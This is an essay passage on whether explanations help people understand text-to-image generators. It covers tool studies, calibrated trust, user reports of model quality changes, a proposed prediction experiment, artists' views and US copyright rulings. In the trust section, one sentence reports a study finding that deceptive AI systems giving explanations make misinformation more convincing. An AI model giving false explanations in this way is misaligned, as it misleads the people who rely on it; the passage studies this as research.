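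That caution is sensible, because the ratings sometimes didn't match what the researchers saw. One man's first few pictures lacked the cat the task required, yet he rated himself "not confused". He later admitted the task had been a little confusing.

The participants' explanations did change. One woman had believed that a more detailed prompt would always give a more detailed picture. After using the guide, she suggested that the generator had missed her instruction to zoom in because it gave priority to other words. This is a better account of why prompts fail, but it could still be the wrong explanation for that picture. A man who had thought the AI looked around the web for pictures of dogs worried afterwards that too much information could "overload" it. The study didn't test whether either could now predict how changing a prompt would change the picture.

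Explanations can also create misconceptions. In an early version of the guide, people clicked on red dots to learn about the objects in a living room. Two computer vision researchers warned that this suggested the generator reasoned about one object at a time, so the team changed the design. The artists who tried the prototype cared more about whether it was clear and engaging, but a clear and engaging explanation can still mislead.

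### Three tools and what their studies measured

A tool could help people make better pictures, make them feel that they understand the generator, or help them predict what it will do. A study that measures one of these benefits may reveal little about the others.

*PromptCharm* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows users which words received the most attention and which parts of the picture correspond to each word. It also offers sliders that strengthen or weaken the attention to a word, automatic prompt rewriting, a style browser, a way to redraw part of a picture and a version history. In one example, a prompt for a wolf and a child produced extra wolves and no child. Halving the attention to "wolf" brought the child into the picture.

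In the first of two experiments, 12 people tried to reproduce target pictures using PromptCharm, a plain text editor and an editor with automatic rewriting, each for one task. The researchers measured how closely the pictures matched with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. PromptCharm averaged 0.648, automatic rewriting 0.574 and the plain editor 0.479. In the second experiment, another 12 people made pictures of their own design and rated how well the results matched their expectations on a seven-point scale. The ratings averaged 5.9 with PromptCharm, 4.8 with automatic rewriting and 4.4 with the plain editor.

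In the first experiment, 11 of 12 participants agreed that seeing each word's attention value was helpful, and one said it showed how to adjust the sliders. But Wang and colleagues compared whole tools, so the gains may have come from the sliders or the style browser rather than the attention display. A slider can also work for someone who misreads the map. In neither experiment did the researchers ask participants to predict the effect of an adjustment before making it.

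*PrompTHis* (Guo, Shao and colleagues, 2024) shows the history of a user's prompts. It arranges the generated pictures on a map so that similar ones sit close together, and connects them with lines labelled with the words that changed. The program gives more weight to changes that repeatedly separate one group of pictures from another. When pictures from a single prompt land in different groups, a dashed outline connects them, so users can see how much the results vary when the wording stays the same.

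This history can reveal a pattern that is easy to miss from one picture to the next. A designer who was stuck noticed that adding "album cover" had led to a group of poor pictures, removed the phrase and got better ones. But the lines only show associations in the prompts the user tried. If someone always added "hospital" and "morning" together, the program could not separate the effects of the two words.

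Guo and colleagues came closest to testing understanding. Eleven postgraduate students examined three recorded sessions and answered questions about them. They scored 82.21% on the themes of each session, 96.92% on the words that distinguished two groups of pictures, and 78.12% on the effects of particular words. Some students described a word's most obvious effect and missed what it did in other contexts. No comparison group answered these questions, so the scores don't show how much the map helped. The students also explained edits whose results they could already see, which is easier than predicting the results of new edits.

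Adaptive Prompt Elicitation addresses a different problem, which is that the system doesn't know what the user wants. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, designed it to ask questions with pictures as the possible answers. It lists the requirements it has inferred in a panel, where the user can correct or add to them, and then writes the prompt. To choose a question, it calculates:

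expected gain = α × H

Here α is the importance of a feature, and H is the entropy of the possible answers, which measures how uncertain the system is about the user's preference. Suppose four flower colours seem equally likely, while the system is 97% sure that the user wants a white coat rather than a blue one. H is about 1.39 for the flowers and 0.13 for the coat. If both features are equally important, the system asks about the flowers.

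The pictures offered as answers use the same seed and settings, and their prompts differ only in the feature in question. The user therefore sees something like a set of counterfactuals, with the flowers in red, yellow or white. If the user picks yellow, the panel lists it as a requirement, so the user can later see where the colour came from.

In an experiment with 128 people, half used this system and half wrote their own prompts. Each person had up to 15 minutes. They rated how well the system helped them express their ideas and get what they had in mind. Total scores averaged 21.84 with the questions and 18.23 without them, a difference of 19.8%. Ratings of workload didn't differ significantly. People seldom used the panel to make corrections. Adding or changing requirements accounted for only 13% of their actions. The panel is useful for showing what the system has inferred about the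 user's wishes, but it doesn't explain how the image model will respond.

| Tool | Better pictures | Feeling of understanding | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peek-Box | Satisfaction ratings only | Yes | Not tested |
| PromptCharm | Similarity to a target, and users' ratings | Ratings of how helpful the features were | Not tested |
| PrompTHis | Not scored | Ratings of how useful the tool was | Not tested, but students explained past edits |
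| Adaptive Prompt Elicitation | Users' ratings | Ratings of support for their ideas, not of understanding the model | Not tested |

*Diffusion Explainer* (2023) presents another tool, which shows how Stable Diffusion works and compares pictures from different versions of a prompt. The paper reports substantial learning benefits for non-experts in a study with 56 participants. However, a user who understands how noise becomes a picture may still not be able to predict whether a particular word will change the flowers.

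One participant in the Peek-Box study doubted that learning the technical background leads to better output, and the PromptCharm results give this some support. On the simplest task, automatic rewriting, which explains nothing, scored 0.707, and PromptCharm scored 0.708. A person who only wants a nice picture may not need an explanation, but a person who wants to know why the flowers are yellow does. Better pictures are not evidence that the explanation was good.

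### Trust that matches reliability

Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable something is. For example, BAGEL's pictures matched its written plans fairly well on colour but poorly on the number of objects. A user with calibrated trust would rely more on a plan that mentions yellow flowers than on one that specifies exactly two plants, and would be worse off if their trust were simply raised.

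*Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (2022) argues that explanations should help people match their trust in a system to how reliable it is. It also cites evidence that people who trust an explanation are more likely to trust the system behind it. A chatbot's invented reason for the yellow flowers could therefore make the image generator seem more dependable than it is.

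Even an explanation with no content can be persuasive. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the request was for five copies, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". With a real reason, 94% agreed. When the request was for 20 copies, the empty reason worked no better than giving none.

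Researchers call an explanation placebic, after placebos, if it contains no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews studies of placebic explanations in AI, and the results are mixed. In one study, they strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier, and in another they led to misplaced trust. But a third study found that they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. The paper also reports that people did significantly better on tests about chess puzzles after useful explanations than after placebic ones. A performance test can therefore distinguish useful explanations from placebic ones when trust ratings might not.

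Explanations can also raise trust without making people feel better able to predict a system. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Pictures, rules and ordinary language all raised overall trust, but ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was did not rise in the same way. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. Each extra point of perceived understanding was associated with about 0.68 points more trust. If people were wrong to think they understood the system, their extra trust was probably unwarranted.

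False explanations are more dangerous than empty ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation. None of these experiments on trust involved image generators. People might be less careful about the colour of some flowers than about a false news story, because so little depends on the flowers.

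### A worse model or a run of bad luck?

Complaints about Google's Nano Banana 2 show how hard it can be to interpret a generator's results. In August 2026, TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* described a Reddit discussion in which users said the model had got worse, and one suspected that Google had deliberately lowered its performance. The reporter was doubtful because Google had announced no update since February.

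The lack of an announcement doesn't settle whether Google switched models. About a month earlier, Google had released a faster, cheaper model, Nano Banana 2 Lite (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite for Faster AI Images*). There is no evidence that Google quietly switched models, though a suspicious user might guess that it had.

Some users had run into real faults. In *Intermittent Blurry Image Generations with Nano Banana Using Identical Prompts*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, users reported that pictures were fine at the smallest size but blurry at larger ones. This suggests a problem with enlarging them, but one user still had to ask whether it was "a processing error, or a policy shift". In *Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 Broken Output*, someone replied to apologise for the disruption and say that a team was looking into it. In *Low image quality in Nano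 Banana Pro 2 on Vertex AI Studio*, a user confirmed that normal quality had returned and asked what had been wrong. These faults may be unrelated to the complaints on Reddit, which were about flat or cartoonish pictures rather than blurry ones.

Chance could produce similar complaints. Suppose 20% of a model's pictures have always looked flat. If a thousand users each make five pictures, about 58 of them will get at least three flat ones, and those users are the most likely to post about it. Their posts would describe their pictures accurately even though the model hadn't changed.

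Detecting a real change takes more pictures than most people make. If the share of flat pictures rose from 20% to 40%, a user would need about 80 pictures from before the change and 80 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a similar discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Drastically worse GPT Image 2 quality over the last 24 hours*, a participant sensibly suggested comparing pictures made with the same prompt and settings before concluding that the model had got worse.

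When a model change is announced, users at least know there is something to compare. Some people disliked the new ChatGPT Images 2.5, and a TechRadar reporter ran tests and agreed with them in *‘The noise patterns are awful’*. But it can be hard to tell when even an announced change took effect. Google Pics, an image editor, began switching to Nano Banana 2.1 on November 16, and *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the change could take up to three days to reach everyone. During those days, two people could have used the same product with different models. Showing the exact model version beside each picture would remove that uncertainty.

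### A prediction test

An explanation that improves a user's mental model should help the user predict what will happen when the prompt changes. Researchers have tested explanations of other systems in a similar way. In *Why do These Match?* (2019), people guessed which pair of images an AI model would judge more similar. On a set of fashion images, they guessed best with a combination of heat maps and named attributes, but they found a different kind of explanation most useful, so asking which they preferred would not have identified the one that best helped them predict the model's judgments.

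The same approach could test explanations of generated pictures. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a doctor holding flowers on a spring morning", and the picture has yellow flowers. The researchers first run this prompt and several edited versions on many seeds, using an open model. They might get these invented results:

| New prompt | Pictures with yellow flowers |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 60% |
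| "Spring" removed | 20% |
| "Doctor" changed to "teacher" | 60% |
| "Photo" changed to "picture" | 60% |
| A child holding flowers on a spring morning | 55% |

These results support the explanation that "spring" makes yellow flowers more likely. They count against the idea that "doctor" does so because yellow suggests recovery, although that may sound just as convincing. The test could then go as follows:

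1. Show everyone the original prompt and picture, and assign people at random to three groups.
2. Give one group the explanation about "spring" and another the false explanation about "doctor", in the same style and at the same length. Give the third group no explanation.
3. Show everyone the edited prompts without their results. For each, ask how likely it is that a new picture will have yellow flowers.
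4. Ask everyone how well they understand the generator and how far they trust it.
5. Generate the new pictures and score the predictions.

The group without an explanation is essential because people might guess that spring flowers are often yellow. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) also stresses the value of such a baseline when it is unclear whether explanations have any effect. The group with the false explanation shows whether people benefit from accurate information or just from having something to think about. Researchers could add a fourth group with an empty explanation, such as "the flowers are yellow because the generator made them yellow".

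The edited prompts need to be chosen carefully. If people have just learned that "spring" matters, removing it mostly tests whether they read the explanation. The picture of the child is a better test because they must apply the explanation to a new scene. Changing "photo" to "picture" identifies people who expect every edit to have an effect.

A suitable score is the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the predicted probability of yellow flowers, and x is 1 if the flowers are yellow and 0 if they aren't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the flowers are yellow and 0.64 if they aren't. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. This method rewards people for being as confident as the evidence justifies, so it tests calibration as well as knowledge.

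It also credits explanations that mention the seed. Suppose 30% of the pictures from another prompt have yellow flowers, and a user has seen one of them. A user who expects yellow again and says 90% will score 0.57 on average. If an explanation persuades the user that the colour was mostly luck, and the user says 30% instead, the average score improves to 0.21, because the user now knows that they can't predict the colour of the next bouquet.

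The most worrying result would be if people given the false explanation predicted worse than people given none, but felt they understood the generator as well as people given the accurate one. Their ratings of understanding would then be useless as evidence that the explanation had helped. If all three groups predicted equally well, the accurate explanation might still be faithful, but it wouldn't have helped anyone with these edits.

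Such a test would need more people than most of the studies of image tools had. If two groups' average scores differ by 0.05, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.075, about 36 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also use several pictures and causes, since a result about spring flowers might not apply to the doctor's gender. At the end, they should tell the people who received the false explanation that it was false, or those people will leave with a worse mental model than they had before.

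## What artists want to know, and what they prefer to discover

Testing whether users can predict the next picture makes sense if they want to predict it, but artists don't always want to. An illustrator working for a client needs the flowers to be the right colour, while an artist who is exploring may welcome an unexpected bouquet. Researchers in explainable AI for the arts disagree about what artists need to know, and some doubt that art needs explaining at all.

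### Explanations for control and criticism

*XAIxArts Manifesto* (Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations can give artists more control over AI tools and help them criticise those tools. It grew out of a 2024 workshop with 39 researchers and artists. It uses "explainability" broadly, to cover training data, bias and effects on society as well as how a model works. Its main complaint is that existing explanations mostly serve productivity and efficiency.

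The argument is strongest when a tool repeatedly does something an artist objects to. An illustrator who keeps getting male doctors can only reword the prompt and hope the result changes. If they learn that a rewriter is adding "man" to the prompt, they can turn it off, choose another product or make the problem public. When only engineers can find this out, artists depend on them to share it. The manifesto therefore calls for regular audits of how explainable art tools are, for programmes that give artists from varied backgrounds access to them, and for consent before anyone uses data in training.

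Some of the artists and hobbyists who tried the Peek-Box guide wanted this kind of information. One told Liu and colleagues that AI tools should get artists' permission before using their work, and another said that knowing the source of the training data would help her trust a tool. Four had no such concerns. One of them wrongly believed that companies train their models on open-source images, so an accurate explanation might have changed his mind.

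The manifesto is a call to action and doesn't test whether explanations give artists more control. It encourages artists to use glitches to reveal how AI works. Glitches can show where a model fails, but they rarely show why.

### Learning by bending the model

Artists may learn more by handling a model than by reading about it. In *Explainability-in-Action*, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025) compare this to a craft, in which people come to know their materials through long practice. They built a plugin for ComfyUI, an open-source program that displays an image generator as a diagram of connected parts. The artist picks a layer and an operation, such as rotating the layer's activations, enlarging them or adding noise, and the plugin applies it at each denoising step that follows. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier call this model bending, after circuit bending, in which musicians rewire toys and synthesizers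 to get unexpected sounds.

In one demonstration, a plugin rotated the activations of different layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 while the prompt, seed and other settings stayed the same. An artist who does this is running a controlled experiment, even if it feels like play. The plugin can also display a layer's activations as images and make small changes to the encoded prompt.

A painter can know how a wet brush will behave without being able to put it into words, and that knowledge is more useful for painting than a theory of fluids. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier think artists could know a generator in the same way, but that the constant supply of new models discourages this, because people try one after another and never get to know any of them well.

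The idea is plausible, but Abuzuraiq and Pasquier report no trial with artists, so there is no evidence yet that bending teaches people what the researchers hope it does. Like steering, bending can change a picture without showing what produced the original. Liu and colleagues describe the understanding people get from experimenting as useful but often fragmented, which leaves them prone to overgeneralising. For example, someone who has bent one layer in fifty portraits may wrongly predict how bending it would change a picture of a bouquet.

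### Does art need explaining?

Arora and Sarkar think the demand for explanation came into art from other fields where it made more sense. A bank owes a reason to someone whose loan its software refuses, but no one is refused anything when an image generator makes a picture of a doctor with yellow flowers.

Arora and Sarkar compare explanations of AI art to the notes on gallery walls. A note raises a work's standing by justifying its place in the gallery, but it also suggests that the work isn't enough by itself. They describe visitors who see an ordinary object in a gallery and wonder whether it is part of the exhibition, until they notice that it has no note. Arora and Sarkar value that moment of disorientation, which an explanation would have prevented. They would rather let people make sense of a work by encountering it. They also imagine an AI that writes gallery notes, mistakes included,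 as part of the art.

This is a good argument about viewers, since someone can enjoy the yellow flowers without hearing about the seed and might enjoy them less afterwards. It applies poorly to people who make pictures for a living, because an illustrator whose client ordered red tulips has to know what to change. Viewers sometimes have good reason to ask for explanations too. If every doctor in an exhibition is a man, a visitor who asks why is making a criticism, and telling them to experience the work more openly would not answer it.

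### Wanting to find out alone

Most people in Liu and colleagues' final study said the guide helped them understand image generation, but four of the 17 resisted using it fully because they feared it would limit their creativity. One, with a background in interaction design, said, "I just kind of go off my own intuition". Another preferred to follow "my own guidance from inside", but he also asked when the guide would be available and said he would recommend it to newcomers in his field.

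Creative freedom may not be the only reason. All four were among the five people who seemed reluctant to admit they were confused, including the graphic designer whose pictures lacked the required cat. People sometimes turn down help to avoid looking as if they need it. Still, the worry about creativity has some basis, since earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite found that guidance in design tools can narrow what people explore. Liu and colleagues recommend optional explanations that people can open while they work. This seems right, because a designer could ignore the explanation while trying out ideas and read it when a picture goes wrong.

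### Surprises at work and at play

In commissioned work, a surprise is usually a problem. Liu and colleagues' tasks resembled a client's brief, because participants had to reproduce a picture they had been given. One participant, with a background in performing arts, found it frustrating to try to match the picture. But a coffee shop owner in their earlier interviews preferred to make his own posters by "all try and fail" rather than hire someone. Unlike a professional designer, he had no client to satisfy and could decide for himself when a poster was good enough. Liu and colleagues' 17 participants mainly used AI for exploring and early ideas, so the study provides little evidence about how designers cope when a client rejects the result.

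In exploratory work, a surprise can become the subject. For *The Prompt Artists* (2023), Chang, Druga and colleagues interviewed 11 users of image generators at a technology company, each of whom had made thousands of images. After noticing that the model got reflections in mirrors slightly wrong, one of them made a series of pictures about it. An artist who builds a style on a glitch has to know when it will happen again, but not what causes it. The style is fragile, because a new model may draw mirrors correctly.

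These artists also had to work against the model's defaults. Common words tended to produce ordinary pictures, so some artists searched thesauruses and architecture blogs for unusual terms. Some ran image searches on their results to check that nobody had made something similar. The most useful explanation for them might be a description of what the model usually produces, so that they can avoid it.

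The interviews took place when many tools accepted only text. Artists can now use sketches, reference photos and local edits, which give them other ways to escape the defaults. But a chat model that rewrites prompts could bury a carefully chosen architectural term among its own more conventional descriptions.

### Who is the author?

The gap between what an artist asks for and what the generator draws also affects whether the artist can copyright the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), concluded that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control over the output to count as its authors. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines most of the expression.

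To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified fog, lighting, composition and "highly detailed wood". The picture showed the cat with its glasses and pipe but left out the wooden surroundings. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the second time. The Office added that the user's lack of control is even clearer when a system rewrites the prompt.

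According to the Copyright Office, revising a prompt a hundred times doesn't make the user the author of the picture, because each attempt only produces another chance result, and copyright doesn't reward effort. Choosing the best result doesn't make the user its author either. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared this to going into a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset. A visitor who finds one hasn't become its author.

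Artists can still own what they contribute. If an artist uploads their own drawing and it remains recognisable in the output, they have copyright in that part. They can also have copyright in creative changes they make afterwards, or in a creative arrangement of several pictures.

### Objections

Pamela Samuelson and two other law professors told the Office that someone who writes a sufficiently detailed prompt should be considered the picture's author if it reflects their original conception. Others pointed out that authors have always made use of chance. Jackson Pollock didn't decide where every drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running doesn't decide when an animal will walk past. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his own body, and the photographer chose the angle and exposure. It said that what matters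 is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

In 1951 a federal appeals court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result and own it. Some people argue that a user who accepts an unexpected picture does the same. But the engraver had made the rest by hand, and someone who only wrote a prompt has no comparable work for the accident to become part of.

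A publishers' association offered a better comparison, with a painter who keeps adding paint until the canvas matches what they had in mind. A user can impose choices on the result by rejecting pictures. Suppose a prompt leaves five details open, each with two equally likely versions. A user who wants one particular combination will need 32 attempts on average. If they persist, they will get all five details as intended, so the Office goes too far when it treats repeated attempts as nothing but dice rolls. But the method soon becomes impractical. With 20 such details, it would take about a million attempts, and a picture has far more than 20. In practice, the user insists on a few details and accepts the rest.

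### What the courts have decided

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" to qualify for copyright. According to the application, a machine had made the picture with no human involvement, so the ruling doesn't settle how much of the work a person has to do.

Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, edited it in Photoshop, enlarged it with other software and won first place for digital art at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and Allen asked a federal court in Colorado to overturn the decision. In his August 2025 motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he cites the prize as evidence that the picture is not "garden variety". Even if the prize shows that the picture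 is good, it doesn't show who determined what it looks like.

Allen's stronger argument is that the U.S. Copyright Office applies a double standard. He objects that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result, while AI users have to show precise control (FKKS, *Copyrighting AI and Art*). The Office answered in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Allen supplied ideas and picked his favourite from the images Midjourney made. The Office had been willing to register his own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim, but he declined.

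The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Even a ruling may leave the general question partly open. The court interprets the law for itself, but it defers to the Office on the facts and considers only the evidence the Office had. So it could find the refusal reasonable for one picture from 2022 without deciding that no prompt could ever be enough.

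The Office based its decision partly on its understanding that Midjourney "does not treat text prompts as direct instructions", as quoted in Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*. That is a fair description of a diffusion model, but a prompt's influence varies from one detail to another. Someone using BAGEL might have real control over colours but very little over the number of objects.

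### Would knowing why amount to control?

Finding out everything about the doctor picture, including the revised prompt, the seed and the feature that made the flowers yellow, wouldn't make an artist its author. An artist who learns after the fact why the flowers are yellow didn't choose the colour. The Office does mention that someone who hires a human artist can "oversee, direct, and understand" the artist's contributions, but even then the hired artist may be the sole author.

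Knowing in advance what will come out doesn't give an artist control either. An artist who has saved the seed, the prompt and the settings can reproduce the picture exactly, down to the folds of the petals, without having decided anything about those folds. This supports the Office's distinction between control and predictability. But it also weakens the Office's argument that getting different pictures from the same prompt shows a lack of control, because fixing the seed removes the variation without giving the artist any more control over the details.

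An explanation can still give the artist control over the next picture. If they learn that "spring" makes yellow flowers more likely, they can keep or remove the word, so the colour becomes partly their choice. That might not be enough for copyright, since "yellow flowers" is still only an idea. A user who specified coordinates for every object, in a system that followed them closely, would have a better claim to the layout, though probably not to the brushwork.

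People can also control something without knowing why it works. Pollock didn't need to understand the physics of paint. An artist who has found that rotating a certain layer makes faces dissolve, and who chooses how strongly to apply it, may have more control over the picture than a researcher who can explain every activation but accepted the first result. No court has ruled on a picture made that way. If one does, a record of what the artist tried, changed and rejected will probably be better evidence than an explanation of how the model produced the picture.
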